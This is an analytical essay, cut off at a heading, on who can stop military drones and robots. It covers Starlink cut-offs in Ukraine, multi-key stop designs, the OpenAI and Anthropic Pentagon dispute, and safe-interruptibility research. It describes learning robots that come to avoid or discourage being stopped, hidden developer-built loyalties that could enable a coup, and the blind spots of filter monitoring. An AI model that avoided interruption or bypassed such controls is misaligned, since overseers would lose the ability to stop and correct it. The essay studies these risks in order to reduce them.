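Starlink's restrictions in Ukraine began with a speed limit. A terminal that moved faster than 90 km/h for two minutes automatically rebooted, which cut the link to the drone carrying it. TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions* puts the threshold at about 75 to 90 km/h, just below the cruising speed of the Russian strike drones. The Institute for the Study of War says one of the faster Russian types flies at 150 to 200 km/h. At 150 km/h, it would cover 5 km in the two minutes before the reboot.

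A speed limit can be enforced without knowing who owns a terminal, but it doesn't affect stationary terminals, such as those in bunkers. To deal with these, Ukraine compiled a whitelist of approved terminals, and SpaceX blocked all others in the country. People with one terminal could register it online, but people with several had to bring them to a government office, so that collaborators couldn't register them remotely for the Russian army.

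Russian units lost their Starlink connections on 4 and 5 February. So did some Ukrainian soldiers who hadn't registered yet, and they couldn't get back online immediately because officials updated the list only once a day. *Russians cut off from the Starlink system*, by the Polish research institute OSW, cites Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, as saying that most Ukrainian users had registered in time and that the cut-off caused their forces no serious problems.

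Both sides described heavy disruption among the Russians. Beskrestnov called it a "disaster" for them and said assaults had stopped in many areas. Andrey Medvedev, a Moscow politician and state broadcasting executive, wrote of a "hellish mess", and a Russian military channel on Telegram admitted that nothing available was as good as Starlink. Ukrainian officials had reason to exaggerate, and Russian bloggers may have wanted to shame their government into buying equipment. But their accounts agree on the main point, so the disruption was probably severe, at least for several days.

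There is also some indirect evidence. Rubicon used to publish videos showing where it had struck, but the Institute for the Study of War noticed that from 4 February its posts about strikes stopped giving specific locations. A Ukrainian brigade in the Zaporizhzhia area also reported fewer assaults and fewer attacks by first-person-view drones. The partisan group Atesh claimed that Russian troops without communications killed 12 of their own men, but TWZ could not verify this.

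The cut-off could stop only those Russian drones that depended on SpaceX. Analysts told RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, that Russia was still using drones with radio control, autonomous guidance or closed networks, although these were slower and less accurate.

### How Russian forces adapted

By 9 February, Russia was delivering large numbers of terminals for its own Yamal and Express satellites to the front, and drone crews were using mesh networks more. The Russian satellites were a poor substitute because, according to The Moscow Times (2026), they have longer delays and their antennas are larger, use more power and are harder to hide.

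Troops also built relays on the ground. A source quoted in CEPA's *Musk Throttles Russia's Battlefield Communications* describes a modem, a relay station two kilometres away, and then another. At that spacing, a 20 km link needs about ten stations. If each works 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten work at the same time only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

Putting the relays on fixed-wing drones avoids some of this, but most such drones fly for only about three hours, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Don't believe in fairy tales*, so keeping one relay in the air all day would take about eight flights. Russian forces also switched to weapons that don't need such a link. In the Zaporizhzhia area, they launched fewer first-person-view drones and more glide bombs.

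A Ukrainian drone commander expected Russia to need about six months to find an alternative, but it took roughly eight. In October, *As Starlink Falters for Ukraine, Russia's Rival Rassvet Network Is Already Flying* (Kirichenko, 2026) reported that Russia's new satellite network, Rassvet ("Dawn"), was small and partly broken, but that Russia was already using it to steer drones over the front. Ukrainian military intelligence also says that Russia uses Rassvet for military communications (Flynn, 2026, *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine*).

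SpaceX's blocking worked as intended, but the whitelist had a weakness too, because it relied on Ukraine to decide correctly who should be on it. According to Khimich, Ukraine discovered that a Russian agent had registered more than 1,000 terminals. Khimich argues that a network open to millions of civilians can't reliably keep out military users, and that someone has to either restrict civilian sales or accept some abuse.

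### Cutting off Ukraine

Ukraine benefited from SpaceX's power in February, but it has also been subject to it. In July 2025, Reuters reported that Elon Musk had told a senior SpaceX engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson in late September 2022, when Ukraine was trying to retake the region. Reuters based this on three people familiar with the order, according to The Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025). Brovko, who summarised the Reuters report for the Ukrainian outlet Babel, writes that engineers deactivated at least a hundred terminals.

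When Elon Musk reportedly limited Ukraine's Starlink access during its 2022 counteroffensive, surveillance drones went dark and artillery units that used Starlink to aim struggled, according to Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine's Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025). Ukrainian troops failed to surround Russian forces at Beryslav, although the counteroffensive later succeeded. Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022* attributes the order to Musk's fear of nuclear escalation. SpaceX called the Reuters report of the order inaccurate, and Musk had earlier publicly denied doing this.

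If the report is right, the supplier had a serious reason to intervene, which was fear of a nuclear war. But Ukraine's army had no say in the decision and could not reverse it. Any supplier with this much power could make a bad decision of this kind as easily as a good one.

Ukraine's drones lost their links again in October 2026. By then, many used Starshield, the version of Starlink that SpaceX sells to governments, mainly to the Pentagon. On 14 October, they began to lose their connections above 160 km/h. The threshold fell to 60–80 km/h the next day and rose again a day later, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026). Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) says the limits came without warning. Eight months earlier, a speed limit had helped to protect Ukraine from Russian drones.

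*Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) reports that on the first day, recorded Ukrainian hits on Russian equipment were 71% below the previous month's average. The figure comes from an open-source project and covers a single day, so part of the drop could be chance. But one commander said his unit had lost more than $1 million worth of drones in the first night. Crews had to keep testing how fast they could fly without losing contact, and slower drones are easier to shoot down.

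The limits also slowed the interceptor drones that Ukraine uses against Shaheds, according to the Reuters story *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (The Straits Times, 2026). Stopping a military drone can therefore endanger civilians it was protecting.

It is still unclear who gave the order. Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that it came from inside the White House, while President Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian refineries. A senior US official replied that the president had never made such a request. Musk first said that the US military or the president decided any such limits. Ten days later, according to Zoria's *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning* (2026), he wrote, "We simply enforced our terms". ABC News' *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown* (2026) reports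 that Vice President Vance hinted at coordination between the White House and Musk, while the secretaries of state and defence denied any government involvement.

This confusion was itself a problem, because Ukraine didn't know whom to persuade. Its officials called the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon to find out. By comparison, when a Californian fire officer orders robotaxis out of an area, the company knows who gave the order and how long it lasts.

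Full speed returned on 24 October, but on 12 November President Zelenskyy announced that the limits were back along the whole front line and in occupied territory. Ukraine was finding workarounds by 1 December, and its NATO allies wanted their own networks (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026, *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*). Kuragina thinks Ukraine's most realistic option is to combine several communication channels with more autonomous drones.

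Using this kind of power seems to weaken it. Russia built substitutes after it lost Starlink, and Ukraine and its allies are now looking for substitutes of their own. If they give their drones more onboard autonomy, SpaceX will be less able to stop those drones, but their own operators may be less able to stop them too. AI companies could hold similar power over robots that rely on a model in the cloud, since they could withdraw the model.

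### Why control of robots could concentrate power

SpaceX could only take away a link, but someone who controlled an army's robots directly could also order them to act. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought. They start from the fact that nobody has ever been able to seize or hold a country alone. Leaders need soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and these people can refuse. In August 1991, for example, Soviet special forces did not carry out a planned assault on the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

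Robots could remove this obstacle. If they do the work of soldiers and obey whoever controls their software, a plotter no longer has to persuade thousands of people. The report describes several ways this could happen. A head of state could openly order that military AI be loyal to them personally. A developer could secretly build in a loyalty that stays hidden until the crucial moment. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is much more capable than anyone else's.

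Central control increases the danger of a takeover, because a plotter needs to capture only one system. But a robot army with full onboard autonomy has the same problem if one company writes all its software. The danger depends on who can give the robots orders or change their programs, wherever the computing happens.

Robots still need technicians to charge, arm and repair them, and those technicians could refuse. This dependence is a real limit on a long occupation, but much less of one on a coup, which may be over in a day or two. Robots with full batteries could keep going long enough to seize a parliament and a television station.

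Human soldiers are an imperfect safeguard. Many coups have succeeded because soldiers obeyed orders. Robots that reliably refused illegal orders might be safer, and Davidson and colleagues recommend designing military AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. This safeguard depends on engineers designing the refusals correctly and on nobody being able to remove them with an update. A robot might also wrongly refuse a lawful order, such as one to withdraw.

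A government can also divide control among many commanders so that nobody can seize the whole force at once, but this makes a lawful recall harder. Suppose 20 commanders each control 500 robots, and the government has an independent 0.95 probability of reaching each one. The chance of reaching all 20 when a ceasefire begins is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A commander who wants to continue the war could also ignore the order.

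A government could avoid this by dividing command of the robots among several people while keeping a central key that can only stop them. Twenty commanders would each direct their own robots, and one order from whoever held the key could halt all 10,000. A plotter with the key couldn't use it to make the robots attack anyone, but a plotter who also had a few hundred loyal soldiers could halt the robots that would have defended the government. The government therefore also has to decide how many people must agree before anyone can use the key.

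### Sharing the keys

Suppose three people hold keys to a fleet: the company's duty manager, its safety officer and an official at the regulator. An attacker has a 1% chance of gaining control of each key in a given year. Each key holder has a 5% chance of being unreachable when needed. Assume for now that these events are independent, and that an attacker who can misuse the keys will do so.

If starting the fleet takes two keys, an attacker needs at least two of the three. The chance of misuse is:

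3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

A legitimate start fails if at least two holders are unreachable:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

If any one of three key holders can stop the fleet, an attacker needs to steal only one key. If each key has an independent 1% chance of being stolen, the chance of misuse is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. A legitimate stop fails only if all three holders are unreachable. If each has an independent 5% chance of being unreachable, the chance of that is 0.05³, or about 0.01%.

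| Keys needed | Chance of misuse in a year | Chance that a legitimate order fails |
|---|---|---|
| The only key, held by one person | 1% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 3% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 14% |

Requiring two of three keys protects better against misuse than relying on one person, and fewer orders would fail because somebody was asleep or out of range. Requiring all three protects very well against misuse, but one order in seven would fail because a keyholder was unavailable.

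Each robot should receive both signatures and verify them itself before it starts. If the fleet server checks them instead and then sends only a "go" command, an intruder who controls the server can skip the check.

Another method, described in *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979), is to split a single key into parts. If any two of three holders should be able to recover the key, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two holders can work out the line, and so the key, from their points. One holder alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Unlike separate signatures, this method has the drawback that the computer that combines the parts then holds the whole key.

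### Different rules for starting and stopping

The rules for starting and stopping a fleet can differ. A company could require two keys to start the fleet and only one to stop it. This suits most civilian fleets because a wrongful start can injure people, while a wrongful stop usually wastes time and money. A start can also wait ten minutes while somebody finds a second key holder, but an emergency stop can't.

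Requiring a second key to stop the fleet would reduce the yearly chance of misuse by about 2.9 percentage points, but raise the chance that a stop fails in a real emergency by about 0.7 percentage points. If the company has one real emergency a year, requiring only one key is better when a failed stop does more than about four times as much harm as a wrongful one. If it has one every ten years, a failed stop has to do more than about 41 times as much harm.

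A warehouse would easily meet either condition, because a wrongful stop loses an hour's work and a failed stop could kill someone. It is much less clear whether Ukraine's interceptor drones would, because a wrongful stop could let a Shahed reach an apartment block. Such a fleet might require two keyholders to agree before stopping every drone, but let any one of them stop the drones in a single district.

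Restarting a fleet after a stop should take two keys, just as starting it does. Otherwise, an attacker with one stolen key could undo a genuine emergency stop. The rule also lets the other two keyholders restart the fleet after a wrongful stop, but they need a way to cancel the third key first, or its holder could stop the fleet again.

In practice, keys are rarely independent. If a tenth of the thefts come from a login system that all three holders share, giving an attacker every key at once, the chance of misuse under the two-key rule rises from 0.03% to about 0.12%. Shared causes affect stopping even more. If one emergency in 100 also knocks out the phone network that all three holders rely on, a one-key stop fails about 1% of the time, roughly 80 times as often as in the table. The holders should therefore use different login systems and networks, and the robots still need a heartbeat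 in case nobody can reach them.

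## Keeping the AI model in the cloud as a limit on weapons

An AI company may be able to halt robots that rely on its cloud model by withdrawing the model, without needing a key. In February 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, argued that keeping its models in the cloud would keep them out of fully autonomous weapons. Its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had dismissed a similar proposal hours earlier.

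Both companies were negotiating with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those two restrictions as well, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department the same day.

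### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a "cloud-only deployment", with no models on edge devices, meaning computers on or near the weapon. OpenAI concludes that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons, because this "would require edge deployment". OpenAI also runs filters, which it can update, to check how the military uses its models. It says this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its limits. Security-cleared OpenAI staff work with the military, and the company can end the contract if the government breaks the terms.

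Keeping the model in the cloud matters because the contract is weaker than OpenAI's stated limit that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The published clause forbids this only where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". The department's policy, Directive 3000.09, restricts autonomous weapons but doesn't ban them.

### Anthropic's objection

The Ukrainian news site Hvylya, citing The Atlantic, reports Anthropic's reasoning as described by a person familiar with the talks. Under the proposal to keep Claude in the cloud, it would have analysed intelligence before operations but made no decisions to kill. Anthropic thought the boundary between cloud and edge was gradual rather than sharp. A mesh network can connect drones to a data centre, and although the drones can operate alone if necessary, commanders will want them connected to the most powerful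 model available. A model on a server in Virginia could then make battlefield decisions without being installed on a drone.

The Pentagon is also moving cloud computing closer to the fighting. A contract that bans edge devices therefore has to specify whether a server in a command vehicle 5 km from the front counts as one.

### The Pentagon's position

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said he wanted "a reliable, steady partner" and "someone who's not going to wig out in the middle", according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*.

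Michael gave the example of a Chinese hypersonic missile that left the US only 90 seconds to respond. He said Anthropic offered exceptions for this case and for a drone swarm, but that he couldn't predict every use for the next 20 years. He also told the court that Anthropic had expected the military to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. Such a call could easily take longer than 90 seconds. Anthropic disputes parts of his account, and the judge found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage restrictions.

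In a memo justifying the ban, Michael warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" its model during a military operation. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that backed the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's ability to withhold technology is an operational risk even if the supplier never intends sabotage. Ukrainian units lost drones when Starlink's speed limits took effect without warning.

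### What the maker can see and cut off

Michael's warning didn't apply to the military's use of Claude. The judge found it undisputed that Anthropic couldn't read the military's requests or "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model. A monitoring program gave the requests risk scores, but the program couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't see the scores, so the company's restrictions existed only in the contract.

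Yet Claude was running in the cloud. In WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails*, the researcher Heather Roff describes Claude as a component of the Maven Smart System, a military data platform on Amazon's cloud. So keeping a model in the cloud doesn't by itself give its maker control. The maker also has to run the servers or the filters, as OpenAI says it does.

| Arrangement | What the maker can see | What the maker can cut off | Effect on drones already in flight |
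|---|---|---|---|
| Maker runs the model and filters in the cloud | Requests and answers | One request or all access | No new answers, but they keep the orders they have |
| Military or a contractor runs the model in the cloud | Nothing, unless the customer shares it | Future versions | None |
| Each drone carries a copy | Nothing, unless the customer shares it | Future versions | None |

Outsiders can't check how much control OpenAI has. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on contracts the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February confirms that its engineers will work inside the military, but the government redacted the whole section on "System Oversight". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo, although he was criticising a competitor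 on the day Anthropic lost its government business.

Even a filter that works as OpenAI describes can miss how the model's answers are used. A request to rank 20 vehicles in a photo by military value could come from an analyst preparing a briefing or from a program that sends a drone to the top-ranked vehicle. The request and the answer would be the same in both cases, so the filter could not distinguish them. OpenAI's engineers could, but only if they can see what happens to the answers.

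Rare violations are also hard to pick out. Suppose the military makes 100,000 requests a day, of which 10 break the rules, and the filter catches 9 of them but wrongly flags one permitted request in 1,000. It flags about 109 requests a day, and only 9 are real violations. If the filter blocks flagged requests automatically, about 100 legitimate requests fail every day, perhaps during a battle. If a person reviews them afterwards, the model will already have answered the 9 that broke the rules.

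### Choosing targets from the cloud

A cloud model doesn't have to fly a drone to choose what it attacks. The work could be divided like this:

1. A reconnaissance drone sends an image to the data centre through a chain of relays.
2. The cloud model selects a vehicle and returns its coordinates and a picture of it.
3. An attack drone flies to the coordinates, where simple onboard software finds the vehicle and steers the last stretch.

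Ukrainian drones already carry software for the last step, but a pilot normally selects the target. Here a cloud model would select it. The coordinates take only a few dozen bytes, and delay matters much less than in remote driving. If the model needs ten seconds, a parked vehicle will still be there, but a truck moving at 15 metres a second will have gone 150 metres, so the onboard software would have to search for it.

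OpenAI's claim about edge deployment is therefore wrong if a fully autonomous weapon is one for which no person chooses the target. The claim holds for weapons that must choose targets after losing their link, so keeping the model in the cloud does restrict an army wherever the enemy can jam. But the army could still use a cloud model to choose targets against opponents with few jammers, or before its drones come within range of the jammers.

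The military already uses cloud models for much of this work. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US forces had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". Roff describes Maven as presenting information to commanders, who make the decisions. Removing that human decision would require changes to a procedure and some software, but the model could stay on the same server.

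There is no public evidence that anyone has connected OpenAI's models to weapons in this way. In September, OpenAI repeated that its signed agreement forbids using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The cloud architecture doesn't enforce this contractual ban.

### Cutting off the model during an attack

A cloud provider can prevent an attack by refusing a request, but cutting off access to the model may not stop an attack that has begun. Suppose an OpenAI model in the cloud assigns targets to 30 drones, each 20 minutes from its target. Five minutes into the flight, OpenAI notices and blocks all access. The drones already have their coordinates, so they fly on for the remaining 15 minutes. OpenAI has prevented a second wave, but only the military can recall the first, and only if its radio link works.

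Withdrawing the cloud model would work much better if every drone needed the model's confirmation just before attacking. As with a heartbeat signal, a drone that received no confirmation would not attack. But a jammer could also block the confirmation, so an army would probably set its drones to continue without it, which would remove the supplier's power to stop them.

Cutting off a weapon can also endanger the people it protects, as with Ukraine's interceptor drones. Michael gave the example of a laser that automatically shoots down drones over a base where soldiers are asleep. The Pentagon has more reason to avoid depending on a supplier if that supplier can reliably stop its weapons.

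A sensible compromise would let the supplier refuse new uses, with notice, but not interrupt an operation. Military commanders would keep a separate means of recall. This would address Michael's concern about a partner that quits partway through an operation, but the supplier would have to accept that it can't call off an attack it objects to.

### Replacing the model

The military may also be able to do without the cloud model. Recognising a tank is a much narrower task than answering any question a user might ask, so a small model on the drone can be good enough. The Intercept cites a New York Times report from August 2026 on fully autonomous drones whose software runs on Nvidia chips. It doesn't say that OpenAI or Anthropic supplied the software. No public contract shows either company putting a model on a drone, but heavy redactions make this weak evidence that neither has done so.

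A cloud model could help build the software that replaces it, by labelling thousands of training images or writing the tracking code. Each request would look like ordinary programming work. Once engineers had installed the software on the drones, cutting off the cloud model would not affect them.

In May, the department signed agreements with seven other companies to use their AI on classified networks, the German broadcaster DW reported. They included OpenAI, Google and Reflection, a startup that makes open-source AI. If the department has its own copy of an open model, the maker can't withdraw it. One company's refusal may therefore cause only a delay, unless the others refuse too.

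Training a model to refuse certain requests has an advantage over filters and withdrawal, because the refusals stay with the model wherever it runs. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. The refusals inconvenienced the agency, but they show that a model can refuse requests without anyone monitoring it. However, anyone who has a copy of the model can retrain it to refuse less.

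The Pentagon seems to have wanted AI models that refuse fewer requests. The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) that a contract document called for models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says it was a draft and that it rejected the wording. The government has redacted the matching section of the February contract, so the public can't see what replaced it.

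### Whether a supplier is free to withdraw

OpenAI's right to end its contract may be hard to use. Before banning Anthropic, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over industry, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Trump's order then gave the military six months to phase Claude out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help. US forces reportedly used Claude in the strikes on Iran a day after the ban. A government that can compel supply for six months can finish many operations before a supplier's withdrawal takes effect.

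Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block military functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

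Anthropic had told the appeals court that it had no remote kill switch. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department can't rely on models "trapped in amber". The judges also held that the law requires no bad motive. Control through training is much slower than the kind Michael's memo described. A supplier could use it to make next year's model refuse a task, but not to stop a drone immediately.

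On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed several rulings that favoured the government (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

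Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. OpenAI could face this choice if it updated a filter and blocked something the military considered lawful and necessary. Its contract may protect it, since OpenAI says it has full control over its filters, but the ruling gives every supplier a reason to use that control sparingly.

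## Whether learning robots come to avoid being stopped

A stop command that works perfectly can still fail to protect people if the robot's software has learned to behave in ways that make them use the command less. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually favours the actions that brought more reward. A stopped robot usually receives no reward, so anything that makes stops rarer tends to raise its total, even if no engineer mentioned stops in the program.

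### A warehouse robot in the rain

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) describe a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Carrying matters more, so the robot should go out. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. These interruptions lower the average reward for going out to 0.5, which is less than the reward for sorting. They have changed the task, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though the rewards for both jobs were correct.

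A learner is "safely interruptible" if interruptions during training don't change what it ends up learning. It should learn the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again, so it neither avoids interruptions nor seeks them.

Whether a learner has this property can depend on one detail of how it scores actions. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a table with a value for each action in each situation. After every step it updates one entry:

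new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (reward + γ × value of the best next action)

Here α sets how fast the table changes, and γ makes later rewards count for less. If a person shuts the robot down outside, Q-learning still scores the trip by the best thing the robot could have done there, which is to carry a box. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action that actually came next, so each shutdown lowers the value of going out. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible if it explores enough. Standard Sarsa isn't, but a version that updates using the action it would have chosen without the interruption is.

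The drawback is that the robot learns nothing from being stopped, even when it could learn something useful, so it keeps going out in the rain and people have to keep fetching it.

The proofs also allow the robot to ignore some stop signals, because a robot that people always stopped in the same place could never learn what lies beyond it. In one permitted schedule, the robot obeys with probability 1 − c/log t at step t, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, it would ignore about 7% of stop signals after a million steps. A smaller c lowers that percentage, but no one would accept an emergency stop that works only most of the time, so a real robot would have to do this exploring in simulation.

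### Two cars on a narrow road

A group of learners can fail even if each uses a method that is safe on its own. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Adam rides in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars earn rewards for arriving quickly and lose some for driving too close to the car ahead.

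Adam often takes control of the car in front and brakes, which slows both cars. But he doesn't brake when Bob's car is very close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely.

To see why, suppose, with made-up numbers, that Bob's car earns 10 points a minute at full speed and 6 when Adam is braking, and loses 1 point a minute for following too closely. If Adam brakes half the time, the car averages 8 points a minute by keeping a safe distance and 9 by following so closely that Adam never brakes.

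Adam's brakes and manual override still work, but if he wants to slow down because of snow on the road, he can't do so safely. An engineer who examined only Adam's car would find nothing wrong with its stop mechanism, because the problem comes from what Bob's car learned from Adam's interruptions. If Adam were malicious, he could brake in a pattern that teaches Bob's car a dangerous habit.

### The definition for many learners

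Orseau and Armstrong's definition compares what a robot learns with the best possible behaviour. In a group, the best behaviour for one car depends on the others, which are still learning too, so there may be no fixed standard to compare it with. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead examine each learning step. Their definition, "dynamic safe interruptibility", has two conditions:

- The learners keep trying every action in every situation, even as θ, the probability that they obey an interruption, rises towards 1.
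- Interruptions don't affect how a learner updates its table. For every learner i in a group of m:

P(Qₜ₊₁⁽ⁱ⁾ = Q | Qₜ⁽¹⁾, …, Qₜ⁽ᵐ⁾, sₜ, aₜ, θₜ) = P(Qₜ₊₁⁽ⁱ⁾ = Q | Qₜ⁽¹⁾, …, Qₜ⁽ᵐ⁾, sₜ, aₜ)

Qₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ is learner i's table at step t, sₜ is the situation and aₜ is the action. The equation means that if we know the current tables, the situation and the action, knowing θ doesn't help us predict how the learner will update its table.

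This is a weaker guarantee than the original definition. Interruptions can still cause the cars to encounter some situations more often than others. If the group could settle into any of several stable patterns of driving, interruptions may influence which one it settles into.

### Which learners meet it

Learners that see everyone's actions can meet the definition. Their tables have a separate entry for each combination of actions, such as "Adam's car brakes while Bob's keeps its distance", so a forced stop is recorded under the actions actually taken and doesn't distort the other entries. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that this works if the learners explore enough and their update rule doesn't itself depend on interruptions. Q-learning qualifies, but ordinary Sarsa doesn't.

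However, the tables grow rapidly with the number of cars. Ten cars with five possible actions each have 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, combinations of actions in every situation. Each car must also still choose its own action, and if it does so by predicting the others from their past behaviour, the interruptions influence its choice again.

Learners that observe only their own actions can fail, and the proof uses a simple game. Two learners, A and B, each choose 0 or 1, and both earn a point if their choices match. Interruptions force A to choose 0 and B to choose 1. Suppose B currently rates 1 higher and, when not interrupted, chooses 0 only 10% of the time, as an experiment. Without interruptions, choosing 0 earns A a point 10% of the time. If B is interrupted on 90% of steps, this falls to 1%. A observes neither B's choices nor the interruptions, so its table records 0 as a worse choice.

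The remedy is to discard every step in which a person interrupted any of the learners. A's remaining data then show the original 10%. In the car example, discarding the minutes when Adam braked leaves 10 points for a safe distance and 9 for following too closely, so Bob's car gains nothing by closing the gap. This works only if every learner receives a signal that an interruption has happened.

Discarding data can also introduce errors, as Orseau and Armstrong warned. The proof avoids this by assuming that interruptions depend on the situation before the robots act, not on what happens afterwards. But people often stop a robot because of what it has just done. Suppose a fast turn tips over one shelf in 100, and a worker presses stop each time one tips. If engineers delete each stop and the few seconds before it, the remaining data will include no fast turns that tipped a shelf.

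### From small tables to real fleets

Discarding every step in which any robot was interrupted leaves a large fleet with less data to learn from. If people interrupt each of 500 robots in one step out of 1,000, independently, about 61% of steps have no interruptions. If they interrupt each robot in one step out of 100, less than 1% of steps have none. A company could discard only the steps in which someone stopped a nearby robot, which seems reasonable in a warehouse, but the proof doesn't cover that approach.

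Central training makes it easier to discard steps affected by an interruption. A server that collects every robot's log can identify which robots were interrupted and when, even if some logs arrive hours late. Robots that learn separately need to receive word of any interruption before each update, so a robot that has lost its link might learn from steps it should have discarded.

The proofs also assume that the number of situations is finite, that every learner observes them completely, and that a table can hold them all. A robot that works from camera images sees only part of its surroundings and uses a neural network instead of a table. El Mhamdi and colleagues left neural networks to future work and warned that a network might fit too closely to the situations that interruptions cause. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments, notes that policy-gradient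 methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of filling in a table, are not safely interruptible without changes.

Changing the source of the reward may help. *Parenting* (2019) used one of these environments, where pressing a button removes the risk of interruption. A learner rewarded only for speed learns to press it. The paper instead trained a learner on a supervisor's preferences between clips of its behaviour, and after 50 queries it avoided the button in all 100 trials. But this method relies on the supervisor recognising when the learner is avoiding interruption. A supervisor can easily spot a learner pressing a purple button in a tiny grid, but may mistake avoidance for impatience when a car follows slightly too closely.

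Recent robot fleets are often designed to learn from interruptions. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one shared model on 16 two-armed robots. When a person took over, the system kept the correction as ordinary training data. The robots reached an average score of 95% on eight tasks, including restocking shelves and making tea. Learning from corrections is sensible, since the best way for a robot to need fewer of them is to do the job properly. But a robot could also receive fewer corrections by discouraging its supervisor from stepping in, and a label of "success" or "failure" at the end of a task may not show which happened.

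Avoidance could also spread through a fleet without being rewarded. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes training that pooled experience from up to 96 robots and copied actions only from successful attempts. Suppose a fleet is trained this way, with every stopped attempt counted as a failure. In 10% of attempts, a robot happens to work so close to its supervisor's hands that reaching for the stop button feels risky, so supervisors stop only 5% of these attempts, compared with 20% of the others. If each new version of the model reproduces the mix of attempts that nobody stopped, the share of attempts made this close to the supervisor's hands rises from 10% to about 12% after one round and 38% after ten. Real training is messier than this example, and robots packing phones at a bench have little opportunity to discourage people from stopping them, but cars in traffic have much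 more.

A robot that accepts interruptions may still be dangerous when it resumes. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, simulated drones whose navigation software keeps a memory of recent events. When a pilot or safety system temporarily took over, the memory kept updating during manoeuvres that the software hadn't chosen, and collisions became more likely after it regained control. The best of three redesigned memories, which took account of the interruption, reduced these collisions by 74%. So a fleet operator also needs to test what happens after a stop, and perhaps clear the robot's memory or make it look around before it moves.

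### The off-switch game

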